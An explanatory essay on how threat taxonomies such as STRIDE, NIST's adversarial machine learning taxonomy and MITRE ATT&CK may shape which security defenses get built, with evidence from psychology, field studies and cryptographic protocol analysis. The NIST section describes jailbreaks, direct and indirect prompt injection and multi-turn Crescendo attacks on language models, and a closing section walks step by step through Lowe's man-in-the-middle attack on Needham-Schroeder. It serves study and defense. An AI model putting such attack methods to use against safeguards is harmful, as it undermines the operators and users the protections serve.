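# How the categories chosen for adversarial research steer which defenses get built

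## Threats, defenses and three ways to sort them

Adversarial research is the study of how systems fail when someone is trying to make them fail. In computer security, researchers and hired testers break into networks and programs to find weaknesses before criminals do. In AI safety, they try to get dangerous instructions out of chatbots or to corrupt the data that models learn from. Both fields have more attacks than anyone can consider one by one, so researchers group them using taxonomies, which are schemes that sort attacks, weaknesses or harms into named categories. Engineers often use taxonomies as checklists when they design a product. A threat missing from the checklist may go undefended, though cost and difficulty can also leave a threat without a defense.

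### Basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software security. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, a memo for Microsoft's product teams, distinguished three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A threat is any possible event, malicious or not, that would have an undesirable effect on a system's resources, such as a stranger reading a private file. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes this possible, such as the wrong permissions on the file. An attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw.

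A defense is any measure that prevents an attack, detects it or limits the damage. Whether a defense works depends on the attacker. Disk encryption protects the files on a stolen laptop, but not from a thief who watched the owner type the password. Researchers therefore write down a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they can do, what they want and what the defender can see.

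### One theft, sorted three ways

Threats can be sorted by attacker access, by exploited mechanism or by harm outcome. Attacker access is what the attacker can see, query, change or run before the attack begins, and sorting by it helps a defender decide who should have access to what. The exploited mechanism is the weakness that makes the attack work, so sorting by mechanism identifies what to fix. The harm outcome is the damage a successful attack causes, and sorting by it leads a defender to ask what most needs protecting.

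Suppose an outsider logs in to a company's database over the internet with a stolen password and copies the customer records. If we sort attacks by access, this is a remote attack by an outsider. The natural defense is to restrict remote access, for instance by accepting connections only from the company's own network.

Sorted by mechanism, the same theft is a failure of authentication, the check that users are who they claim to be, because a password alone was enough to get into the database. A defender who classifies it this way will add multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code from the user's phone.

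When attacks are sorted by harm, the use of a stolen login to retrieve a company's records counts as a leak of private data. The company can delete records it no longer needs, cap how many records one login can retrieve, or encrypt the records it keeps. Encryption helps only if the stolen login doesn't give access to the key, because many databases decrypt records automatically for anyone who has signed in.

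Any of these defenses might have prevented or limited this theft, but they differ in which other threats they address. Restricting remote access also blocks an outsider who exploits a software bug, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee working on site. Multifactor authentication does little to stop the outsider exploiting the bug. Limits on the data reduce the damage in all these cases but don't prevent any of the break-ins.

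Something close to this happened in 2024 to customers of Snowflake, a company that stores data for other businesses. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant had notified about 165 potentially exposed customers. The thieves got most of the passwords from infostealers, malware that copies login details from infected computers, and some of the passwords dated back to November 2020. Mandiant found three common factors: the accounts lacked multifactor authentication, the stolen passwords still worked, and no network rules limited access to trusted locations. In a statement quoted by TechTarget, Mandiant said that in many cases customers had not changed the credentials for as long as four years.

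Two of Mandiant's factors concern the mechanism, one concerns access, and none concerns how much data each login could reach. Snowflake's advice to customers had the same emphasis. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, repeated that advice in an article that also discussed reducing harm by limiting the data exposed.

Practical guidance often pairs a label with a defense in this way. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS), matches the attack types in Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report with recommended controls. It recommends a software inventory and continuous vulnerability management for attacks on software vulnerabilities, and secure configuration and tighter management of accounts and access for credential abuse, which includes the use of stolen passwords.

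The apparent size of each category depends on the sorting rule. Software vulnerabilities were the first point of entry in 31% of breaches and credential abuse in 13%, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. But credential abuse occurred at some point in 39% of breaches, as CIS notes. Part of the fall to 13% also came from relabeling, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026), because Verizon had made pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story, a separate category. A manager who saw only the 13% would have some reason to move money from passwords to patching, but much less after seeing the 39%.

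### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers commonly sort harms by the property that the victim loses. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* defines the three standard properties. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can access the data. Integrity means that only appropriate people change data and resources, and only in appropriate ways. Availability means that systems are ready when people need them and perform acceptably. If an intruder steals a company's customer records, the company loses confidentiality. If the intruder alters the customers' balances, it loses integrity, and if the intruder locks everyone out of the database, it loses availability.

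The same article adds three more properties. Authentication establishes who a user is, authorization determines what that user may do, and nonrepudiation means that users cannot do something and later deny it. These differ somewhat from the first three. A failed identity check matters mainly because of what the stranger does next, such as reading a customer's records, which harms the customer directly. A list of all six therefore combines things worth protecting with the controls that protect them.

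### Microsoft's STRIDE list

Kohnfelder and Garg's memo introduced STRIDE, a list of six threats whose initials spell the name. Each threat corresponds to the loss of one of the six properties above. STRIDE is meant for use while a product is still being designed. Engineers diagram the system's processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, as Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) describes, and then go through the six threats to find what could go wrong.

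- Spoofing is posing as someone or something else, for example by forging an email or using false credentials. It defeats authentication. It names a mechanism, since few attackers impersonate people for its own sake.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission, for example altering a message as it crosses a network. It damages integrity. It is usually an outcome, but an intruder who edits a security log is using it as a means.
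- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise, as when a user deletes sensitive files on a system that keeps no record of who opened them. It is an outcome: the victim has lost the ability to hold anyone to account.
- Information disclosure is exposing information to people with no right to see it. It is an outcome, the loss of confidentiality.
- Denial of service is making a system unusable or slow, for example by flooding a server with traffic until it crashes. It too is an outcome, the loss of availability.
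- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers that the system should have withheld, as when an ordinary user exploits a programming error to become an administrator. It defeats authorization and is mostly a mechanism, a step toward whatever the attacker wants to do with the new powers.

Even the STRIDE categories that name a mechanism are broad. Kohnfelder and Garg listed separate vulnerabilities under spoofing, such as unencrypted passwords and missing checks on message order, each with its own fix.

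Kohnfelder and Garg noted that one category of threat can lead to another. Elevation of privilege can enable tampering, spoofing can hide who performed an action, and either can expose private data. This makes it hard to give each incident a single label. In the stolen-password theft, the thief uses false credentials, which is spoofing, and takes private records, which is information disclosure. Under the memo's distinction, disclosure means the intruder reaches the data directly, without having to impersonate a legitimate user. The theft therefore belongs under spoofing, and an engineer counting incidents by letter would record no disclosure.

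Some later descriptions, including one from Microsoft in 2012, present STRIDE as a refinement of the three standard properties. Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a university handout adapted from a textbook, fits all six categories into those properties by treating spoofing as a loss of "integrity of origin". This makes the list appear to sort threats purely by harm, but only by stretching integrity to cover a false identity.

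No letter in STRIDE stands for attacker access. Kohnfelder and Garg put threats that depend on a privileged position in a separate part of the memo, under a heading that placed them beyond the basic threats. These include someone with physical access to the machine and the rogue administrator, against whom they thought a product could do very little. Another is privilege misuse, such as browsing an untrusted website from an administrator's account, which they called "one of the very common attacks" on Microsoft products. They set these threats aside because software alone could not fully address them, so here the difficulty of defense shaped the categories. They still asked teams to consider such threats and explain which ones a product left open. Denial of service has its own letter, but they described it as among the hardest threats to deal with and accepted that leaving it unaddressed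 was often reasonable if the team explained why.

Microsoft later applied the approach to machine learning. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) gives each attack a parallel from traditional security and a severity rating. When an attacker alters an input so that a model assigns it to a class the attacker has chosen, the paper compares the attack to remote elevation of privilege and rates it critical. When the attacker will accept any wrong answer, the paper compares the attack to a temporary denial of service and rates it one step lower, but recommends the same defenses.

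In other cases the label determines who responds. Membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, is "a privacy issue, not a security issue", so it goes to privacy staff. Repurposing a model for a task its creator never intended is an abuse scenario, and staff are more likely to disable the account than open a security incident. These are Microsoft's written instructions to its teams, and they don't show whether the teams followed them.

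### NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), classifies attacks by five criteria: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, the attacker's goal, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge. It treats predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, separately from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

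For generative AI, the scheme first divides attacks by the attacker's goal. Three of the goals are violations of availability, integrity and privacy, with privacy replacing confidentiality. The fourth is misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. Within each goal, attacks are sorted by the attacker's access. An attacker may control some of the training data, query the finished model, control documents or web pages that the model will read, or modify the model itself. The named attacks, many of which are mechanisms, form the third level.

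A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection uses text from an untrusted source to override the application designer's instructions, which is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides commands in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim. These terms reflect three ways to sort attacks. "Jailbreak" describes what the attacker achieves, "prompt injection" describes a weakness, and "indirect" describes the attacker's access.

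The taxonomy's index shows this mixture. Prompt injection appears under all four goals, and indirect prompt injection under three of them. Supply chain attacks are listed alongside the goals as a fifth heading, even though they are a route into the system. Vassilev and colleagues explain that techniques repeat because the same technique can serve different goals. Some placements are harder to justify. For example, Crescendo, an attack that leads a model toward a forbidden answer over several seemingly harmless messages, is listed under automated attacks, although its first version was manual.

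The definition of misuse enablement has a more consequential limit. It requires the attacker to circumvent a restriction, and Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not specify the kind of misuse. This makes the category general, since the same tricks work for many kinds of forbidden help. But someone who assembles something harmful from permitted answers has arguably not circumvented any restriction, so the definition may not cover them.

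Other schemes order the axes differently. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 papers on prompt-based attacks and defenses against them, divides attacks first by access, meaning whether the attacker can only exchange messages with the model or can also reach its internal workings. It then divides them by mechanism, and gives an attack every label that applies.

A mixed list, which sorts some threats by access and others by harm, is convenient for an engineer, who can look up a threat from whichever fact is known. But gaps are harder to see in a mixed list than in a grid with access on one side and harm on the other. An empty cell in the grid prompts readers to ask whether that combination is impossible or just unstudied.

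### Measuring attacks and defenses

Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal. If 30 of 100 harmful requests get a harmful answer, the rate is 30%.

An attack's measured success rate depends on the whole test as much as on the attack. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks, each limited to a single turn of conversation, on 11 models with nine defenses. They used 100 harmful requests and had three automated judges decide whether the answers were harmful. Some success rates were low because the model failed to carry out the disguised request rather than because it refused. The measured rate also changed when the same answers were judged again with a different description of the harmful behavior. Vassilev and colleagues likewise complain that results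 across the field are routinely incomparable because studies use different assumptions and methods.

A defense can also reach a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so researchers need to measure its false positives too, the harmless cases it treats as attacks. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless requests would stop 10,000 out of every million. Hong and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary tasks and found that some defenses reduced harmful answers but made the models worse at those tasks.

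Both rates depend on the unit of judgment, the thing that a defense labels safe or unsafe, such as a network packet, a prompt, a conversation or an account. Some of the defenses that Vassilev and colleagues describe classify a single input or output, while others log a user's activity so that the operator can ban the account. A filter that examines each prompt separately cannot detect a pattern that appears only across ten prompts. Designers of network intrusion detectors faced this problem long before chatbots existed.

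## The claim that categories steer defenses

A company may check each prompt separately because nobody there has thought about harm spread over several prompts. Or its engineers may know about that threat and have decided storing and comparing prompts would cost too much. Adding the threat to the company's checklist would help only in the first case.

Categories steer defenses if using them changes which defenses people research, fund or deploy. A close match between a list of threats and the defenses on sale doesn't show steering, because someone may have written the list to describe problems people were already working on.

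### The steps of the argument

The argument that categories steer defenses has three premises, and each could be false.

1. Researchers and engineers write test cases for the threats on their list. This is false if most test cases come from elsewhere, such as incident reports or open-ended attempts to break a system, and people assign them to categories afterwards.
2. The test cases determine what developers measure. This is false if developers learn as much about failures from monitoring live systems, from user complaints or from actual break-ins.
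3. Measured results attract papers, funding and purchases. This is false if reviewers, funders and customers pay little attention to the scores, or if researchers only measure problems that already have funding.

If all three hold, a threat without a category will get fewer tests, less attention and eventually fewer defenses. Even then, a defense built for a listed threat may also stop an unlisted one, as limits on remote access can.

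Institutions sometimes build these links deliberately. The US Defense Department rated computer systems by the classes in its Orange Book, and its research agency, DARPA, sponsored test data that many researchers used to evaluate intrusion detectors. Most links are looser, and each link that holds only some of the time weakens the effect of a missing category.

### What people overlook when a list is incomplete

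The best-known experiment on incomplete lists is about cars that won't start. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein first published it in 1978 and described it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure into its possible causes. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief) and a seventh labeled "All Other Problems". Two further groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed.

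All the students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch accounted for. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. A student who noticed what was missing should have moved its share into "other".

| Participants | Branches removed | Average share given to "other" | Share needed to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | n/a |
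| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | n/a |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students with the first shortened tree moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "other", and those with the second moved a little over a quarter. Both groups gave the rest to the branches they could still see. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. If security teams behave the same way, a short list of threats could make the entire system look safer.

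The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues described them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing share, well over twice the proportion that students moved with the same branches removed. The groups were small, though. Similarly, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust fully.

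Psychologists have disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes the tree doesn't mention (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs and count it under a branch they can see (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow found that availability produced the effect and ambiguous categories added to it.

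These explanations have different consequences for security. Engineers who never think of a threat will not defend against it, while those who put an unlisted threat in a related category may still defend against it, though perhaps with a poorly suited tool.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) offers another explanation, which doesn't involve forgetting. Its five studies suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little. With seven categories they start at about 14% each, and with four at 25%, so removing branches raises the estimates for those that remain. Knowledge of the subject reduced this bias, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it. The paper concludes that earlier explanations of the fault-tree result cannot fully account for the pattern.

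Grouping also affects how people divide money. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that people tend to spread money over whatever groups they see, so regrouping the same beneficiaries changes how much each receives. If a funder splits a budget evenly between prompt attacks and data poisoning, each gets half. If prompt attacks are then divided into three headings, an even split gives them three quarters. The effect was weaker in people with relevant experience or strong preferences, and an agency's specialist staff presumably have both.

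Together these experiments make steering plausible, since they show that changing only the categories changes people's estimates and allocations. But the participants made their judgments in a short session and didn't face the consequences, whereas a security team may discover that its list omitted something when an attacker exploits the gap.

### What engineers find when they have a list

STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six threat categories, offers a more realistic test. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students in computer science over three years as they analyzed a digital publishing system for newspapers. Working in teams, mostly of four, the students applied STRIDE to a diagram of the system and documented each threat they found. They used a catalog of 12 "threat trees", which listed specific threats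 within the categories.

In the first two years, the average team found 21 valid threats, reported 5 invalid ones and missed 39. Teams found an average of 36% of the applicable threats. (This is the mean of the teams' percentages, so it differs slightly from 21 out of 60.) In the third year, when the system already had some security controls, the average was 31%. Teams varied widely. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

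Scandariato and colleagues counted misses against STRIDE's own catalog, so every one of those overlooked threats had a category, and the study can't show how often teams miss threats that the catalog leaves out. But it shows that naming a threat doesn't ensure that anyone considers it. Teams overlooked more threats in denial of service than in any other category, almost three times as many as they found there. The catalog had up to 20 entries for denial of service, and the researchers had the impression that the number overwhelmed the students. The researchers saw no particular threat that teams repeatedly forgot.

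The third year produced more direct evidence that a checklist can change defenses. Before using STRIDE, four teams wrote requirements for authentication and authorization. All four neglected authentication, although the assignment asked for it, and assumed that some login mechanism existed. After the STRIDE analysis, they required hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted transmission of login details, sessions that expire and, in some cases, monitoring for suspicious login attempts. They also considered how the system should prove its identity to customers, which they had ignored before.

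The method also affected how the teams wrote requirements. Some requirements protected data stores instead of the information inside them, which Scandariato and colleagues attributed to STRIDE's diagrams. They presented the comparison only as a preliminary observation because there were four teams and no control group. The teams had also spent longer with the system when they wrote the second set, which could explain part of the improvement.

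Results can depend on the procedure as well as the categories. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who assessed risk at the start found twice as many high-priority threats, while those who assessed it last found more medium- and low-priority ones and finished early. The techniques did not differ in productivity or in how soon participants found high-priority threats. A study that attributes differences between teams to their categories would have to keep the procedure the same across teams.

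### Security products and the ATT&CK catalog

The MITRE Corporation, a US nonprofit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalog of what real attackers have done. Its "tactics" are the attackers' aims, such as stealing credentials. Its "techniques" are their general methods, and its "procedures" are the specific ways particular groups carried out those methods. Version 11 had 14 tactics and 191 techniques.

In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), Virkud, Inam and colleagues studied how three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, use the catalog. These products watch an organization's computers for signs of attack, largely by using rules that search for particular events. For example, one Carbon Black rule looks for a Windows utility clearing the system's logs, and an analyst has labeled that rule with the technique "Indicator Removal". A product "covers"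 a technique if at least one of its rules is labeled with it.

Coverage of the ATT&CK catalog has commercial value. In a 2020 survey of security professionals that Virkud and colleagues cite, 57% used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked. The researchers found at least 19 vendors that mentioned ATT&CK in advertisements. Staff at a leading cyber risk assessment company told them that customers often chose products by advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". These findings are the best evidence that measured results attract purchases, although the claim about customers comes from one company's staff.

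Vendors therefore have good reason to write a rule for every technique, but their rule sets from October 2022 covered only 48% to 55% of techniques. The rules that vendors rated as high risk covered 25% of techniques for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. (Carbon Black published no risk scores.) Fifty-three techniques, or 28%, had no rule in any of the three products.

To find out why, the researchers examined the catalog's descriptions of those 53 techniques. They judged that 21 had no effective method of detection, often because any rule would raise too many false alarms, and another 9 had only vague advice on detection. Thirteen involved infrastructure other than the computers the products monitor, and 8 took place on third-party systems, as when an attacker studies a company's social media. Detecting four required following a chain of events, which rule-based products often can't do. The researchers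 found at least one reason for all but two techniques, and more than one for some. These were their own judgments, since no vendor supplied a list of reasons, but they suggest that difficulty explains most of the gaps.

The three products also favored similar techniques. The rank correlation between each pair of products was between 0.63 and 0.74, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. A shared catalog alone can't explain why vendors leave out the same parts of it. They probably face the same attacks and technical limits.

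Coverage is a poor guide to which threats a product detects. The researchers identified 37 specific threats, such as a piece of malware or a software flaw, that at least two products had rules for. For 19 of these threats, the products had no technique label in common, and they agreed completely on only one. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic's analysts labeled the behavior as a way to control the victim's computer, while Splunk's labeled it as a way to steal data. The two products therefore got credit for covering different parts of the catalog, even though they detected almost the same thing.

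A technique may also count as covered when it has only one rule, even though attackers can carry it out in many ways. About a tenth of the techniques the products covered had a single rule. The coverage figure is therefore based on the catalog's labels, while the rules depend on which behavior the software can observe and distinguish from ordinary activity.

Virkud and colleagues excluded the few rules without ATT&CK labels, so their study can't show whether vendors neglect threats that ATT&CK omits. MITRE adds only behavior that investigators have repeatedly verified, and its staff told the researchers that people often wrongly assume ATT&CK is complete. In its guidance, MITRE also warns against using ATT&CK as a checklist.

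### Three ideas from sociology

Sociologists have studied similar effects in medicine, environmental science and finance. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined classifications including the international list of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They wrote that "each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another", which they regarded as inescapable and not necessarily bad.

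One of Bowker and Star's cases was a classification of nursing work. Much of what nurses do, such as reassuring a patient, had been hard to see in hospital records. A group of nurses named and defined such tasks so that hospitals could count them and researchers could study them. Bowker and Star noted a drawback, which is that once managers can count a task, they can also monitor and control it. The case resembles the steering argument because a category makes an activity countable, and the count then influences how an institution treats it. But the category didn't reveal the work to the nurses, who already knew about it and wanted recognition for it.

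In a 2010 article, Scott Frickel, David Hess and colleagues used the term "undone science" for research that social movements or other civil society groups consider worthwhile but that goes unfunded, incomplete or ignored. One of their cases concerned people living near petrochemical plants, who collected short air samples when pollution seemed worst. Official standards set limits for average exposure over much longer periods, so regulators could easily dismiss a sample taken over a few minutes. The unit of measurement made a harm hard to demonstrate, because a long average hides a brief peak. Checking prompts one at a time similarly misses a pattern that spans many prompts.

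Frickel and colleagues put much of the blame for undone science on the power of governments, companies and scientific elites to set research agendas. Their account partly supports a rival to the steering claim, since an agency that prefers not to study a problem has little reason to create a category for it. The term also applies only to gaps that someone outside the institution has noticed, so it would not cover a threat that nobody has noticed.

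Donald MacKenzie, in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), asked whether financial models change the markets they describe. His main example was the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell something at a fixed price. When a large options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices differed noticeably from the formula's. Traders began to use the formula, and over the following years prices moved closer to it. MacKenzie used the term "Barnesian performativity" for cases where using a model makes the world more like it. He recognized that other changes, including cheaper trading, had helped. The fit worsened after the crash of 1987, and he considered whether using a model can also make it less accurate, which he called "counterperformativity".

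Either effect could occur in security. If vendors built products to cover ATT&CK, the defenses on sale would come to resemble the catalog. The coverage figures show that this has happened only partly, perhaps more in advertising than in detection rules. Attackers who expect defenders to rely on the catalog have a reason to switch to methods outside it, and if they did, the catalog would describe their behavior less accurately.

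### Rival explanations

The main alternative to the claim that categories steer defenses is that practical pressures determine which defenses get built, and categories merely record the result. The pressure with the clearest evidence is the difficulty of defending against an attack, which accounts for most of the gaps in ATT&CK coverage and led Kohnfelder and Garg to leave the rogue administrator out of STRIDE.

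Ease of measurement could produce the same pattern. A researcher can test a single prompt by sending it and judging one answer. Testing misuse spread over a week requires inventing a plausible user, deciding which requests belong together and judging the combined result. Researchers would then publish more on single prompts, create finer categories for them and build more defenses against them, even if nobody consulted a taxonomy.

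Defenses also follow the interests of whoever pays. *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, a post on the blog of the threat modeling consultancy Shostack + Friends, notes that much academic work on language model security dealt with model theft. Preventing theft is a priority for companies that make models, but perhaps less important than stopping a model from helping someone plan a mass shooting. The post also asks whether specific threats lead to specific defenses, or whether the available defenses are so few that finer analysis helps little. If a company's only options are filtering prompts and banning accounts, a better taxonomy may not change its choice.

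Finally, people defend against attacks they have already seen. Slovic and colleagues quote a study of flood plains in which residents' recent experience of floods seemed to limit the losses that managers worried about. Focusing on past attacks can leave a new threat without a defense, whether or not anyone uses a taxonomy.

A correlation between categories and defenses can't show whether the categories steered the defenses. Slovic and colleagues faced the same problem when they compared newspaper coverage of causes of death with people's estimates of how common those causes were. The two were closely related, even after the researchers allowed for actual death rates. The researchers accepted that newspapers might have distorted people's beliefs, or that editors might have printed what readers already cared about.

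In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 people who built machine learning models or prepared data for them. The interviews covered attacks that extract private information from a model, corrupt its training data or make it misclassify an input. Researchers had named and studied all of these attacks for years, but nearly half of the participants had never heard of this field of research, and only one had implemented a defense.

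Mink and colleagues grouped the obstacles into three kinds. Participants had little reason or opportunity to learn about the attacks, they couldn't assess the risk to their own systems, and their organizations discouraged them from building defenses. Almost none had tested a model against an attacker before release, and none reported monitoring models for such attacks afterwards. It was often unclear who was responsible for defending a model, and the machine learning and security teams barely communicated. Participants also lacked defenses ready to use in a product. Defenses with formal guarantees often make a model less accurate or more complex.

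Much of this supports the rival explanations. The categories existed in the research literature, but firms did nothing. The participant who described working to requirements for such attacks was a defense contractor whose team met them regularly. In most commercial projects, neither clients nor managers asked for protection.

But other lists did influence the participants, who studied whatever their projects, compliance courses and degrees required. The compliance courses covered passwords, access to data and phishing, and nobody reported learning about attacks on models from them. One participant said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields", and several others assumed that security was irrelevant to their work. This suggests that a category in a research paper has little effect on a firm until it appears in a requirement. The study can't show that adding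 it to the requirements would be enough. The participants were freelancers recruited through the website Upwork, and Mink and colleagues caution against generalizing from them.

### Defining neglect

A threat is neglected if it gets less defensive work than its expected harm and the difficulty of defending against it justify. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. Difficulty matters because more work on an unsolvable problem achieves nothing.

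For example, suppose password theft costs a company an expected $10 million a year, and spending another $1 million on defenses would reduce that by 10%. Fraud by employees costs $2 million a year, and the same $1 million would cut it in half. Each investment would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, so the company has no reason to prefer either, although password theft is five times as costly. If the extra money would instead prevent 80% of the fraud, the benefit would rise to $1.6 million, and a company that kept putting its next $1 million into passwords would be neglecting fraud.

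Counting papers, benchmarks or products is therefore not enough to show that a problem is neglected. That also requires estimates of the harm and of what a defense could achieve. The fault-tree experiments suggest that experts who estimate harm from an incomplete list will tend to underestimate whatever is missing, so the estimates should come from incident data or from people who haven't seen the list.

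A company's neglect of a threat also doesn't establish that research categories steered its defenses. The company may neglect the threat because its customers don't care about it, or because someone else bears the damage.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to give teams of engineers the same system, budget and incident reports, randomly assign them different taxonomies, and compare the defenses they choose. The fault-tree studies did something similar with estimates, and Scandariato and colleagues did part of it with security requirements, but without random assignment. If the teams chose the same defenses whichever taxonomy they had, steering would look unlikely, at least at the design stage.

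Changes to existing taxonomies can serve as natural experiments. For example, Verizon decided to count pretexting separately from credential abuse. If companies then spent less on protecting passwords although password theft was as common as before, the change in categories would have influenced them. Researchers could also study attacks that became more common while the taxonomy stayed the same. If defenses against those attacks spread anyway, that would support the view that firms respond to attacks.

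Defenses that were already common before a category appeared can't be a result of it. When a defense appears soon after a category, the timing is weaker evidence of the category's influence than it seems, since a serious incident may have prompted both.

A fall in the cost of a defense would provide another test. If cost was the obstacle, firms should adopt the cheaper defense without waiting for a new category. If they had overlooked the threat, the lower price would make little difference until someone pointed out the threat. Interviews can help distinguish these cases, because an engineer who can describe a threat and explain why the product doesn't defend against it has not overlooked it.

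Several explanations may hold at once. Researchers might create categories for the attacks that are easiest to measure, and funders might then use those categories to divide their budgets. Ease of measurement would be the original cause, but changing the categories could still change where the money goes. To detect the effect of the categories, researchers would need to compare threats that are equally harmful, equally hard to defend against and equally easy to measure, but only some of which have their own category.

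## Sorting threats by what the attacker can reach

Sorting by access starts with a list of what the attacker can see and do. Engineers then try to build a system that is secure against any attacker within those limits. In the early 1980s cryptographers defined such a list mathematically, which let them prove that some systems were secure. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can do something not on the list.

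### An attacker who controls the network

Public-key encryption gives each user two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner can decrypt it, using the private key. This protects the message from an attacker who only listens. But computers exchange encrypted messages in a fixed sequence, called a protocol, and an attacker who interferes with that sequence can sometimes learn the contents of a message without breaking the encryption.

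*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) defines an attacker who can obtain any message on the network, alter it and impersonate other people. The attacker is also a legitimate user, who can start conversations with others and receive messages from them. But the attacker can't break the encryption, tamper with the directory of public keys or learn anyone else's private key.

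In one of their examples, Alice sends Bob a secret encrypted with his public key, with her name attached in plain text, and Bob confirms by sending the secret back encrypted with her public key. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with their own and forwards it. Bob then encrypts his reply with the attacker's key, so the attacker can read the secret. Putting Alice's name inside the encrypted part prevents this. However, adding another layer of encryption to the repaired protocol makes it breakable again.

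Because the model fixed the attacker's possible moves, Dolev and Yao could prove which protocols were secure. They showed that a protocol using only encryption and decryption is secure if and only if it meets two conditions. The first message must carry a layer of encryption under the sender's or receiver's public key, and nobody may apply their private key in a reply without also applying their public key. For protocols that add names to messages, they gave an algorithm that checks security in a practical amount of time. Dolev, Even and Karp published an improved algorithm.

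### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two users confirm each other's identity. It has seven messages:

1. Alice asks a trusted server for Bob's public key.
2. The server sends the key and Bob's name, signed with the server's private key.
3. Alice picks a nonce, a random number for a single use. She sends it to Bob with her name, encrypted with Bob's public key.
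4. Bob asks the server for Alice's public key.
5. The server sends that key and Alice's name, also signed.
6. Bob returns Alice's nonce together with a new one of his own, encrypted with Alice's public key.
7. Alice returns Bob's nonce, encrypted with his public key.

Only Bob can read message 3, so Alice concludes from message 6 that she is talking to Bob. Only Alice can read message 6, so Bob concludes from message 7 that he is talking to Alice.

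In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, Lowe (1995) showed that Bob's conclusion can be wrong. The attack starts when Alice opens an ordinary conversation with a dishonest user, Mallory. If we assume that everyone already has the right public keys, only messages 3, 6 and 7 remain.

1. Alice sends Mallory her nonce and her name, encrypted with Mallory's key.
2. Mallory decrypts the message, encrypts it again with Bob's key and sends it to Bob, posing as Alice.
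3. Bob replies with both nonces, encrypted with Alice's key. Mallory intercepts the reply but can't read it.
4. Mallory forwards the reply unchanged to Alice. It has the form she expects from Mallory, so she decrypts it and sends back Bob's nonce, encrypted with Mallory's key.
5. Mallory reads Bob's nonce, encrypts it with Bob's key and sends it to him.

Bob now believes that Alice has opened a session with him. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can send him a request to transfer Alice's money, with both nonces as proof of identity. Lowe fixed this by adding Bob's name to message 6. Alice expects a reply from Mallory, so she would then see the wrong name and stop.

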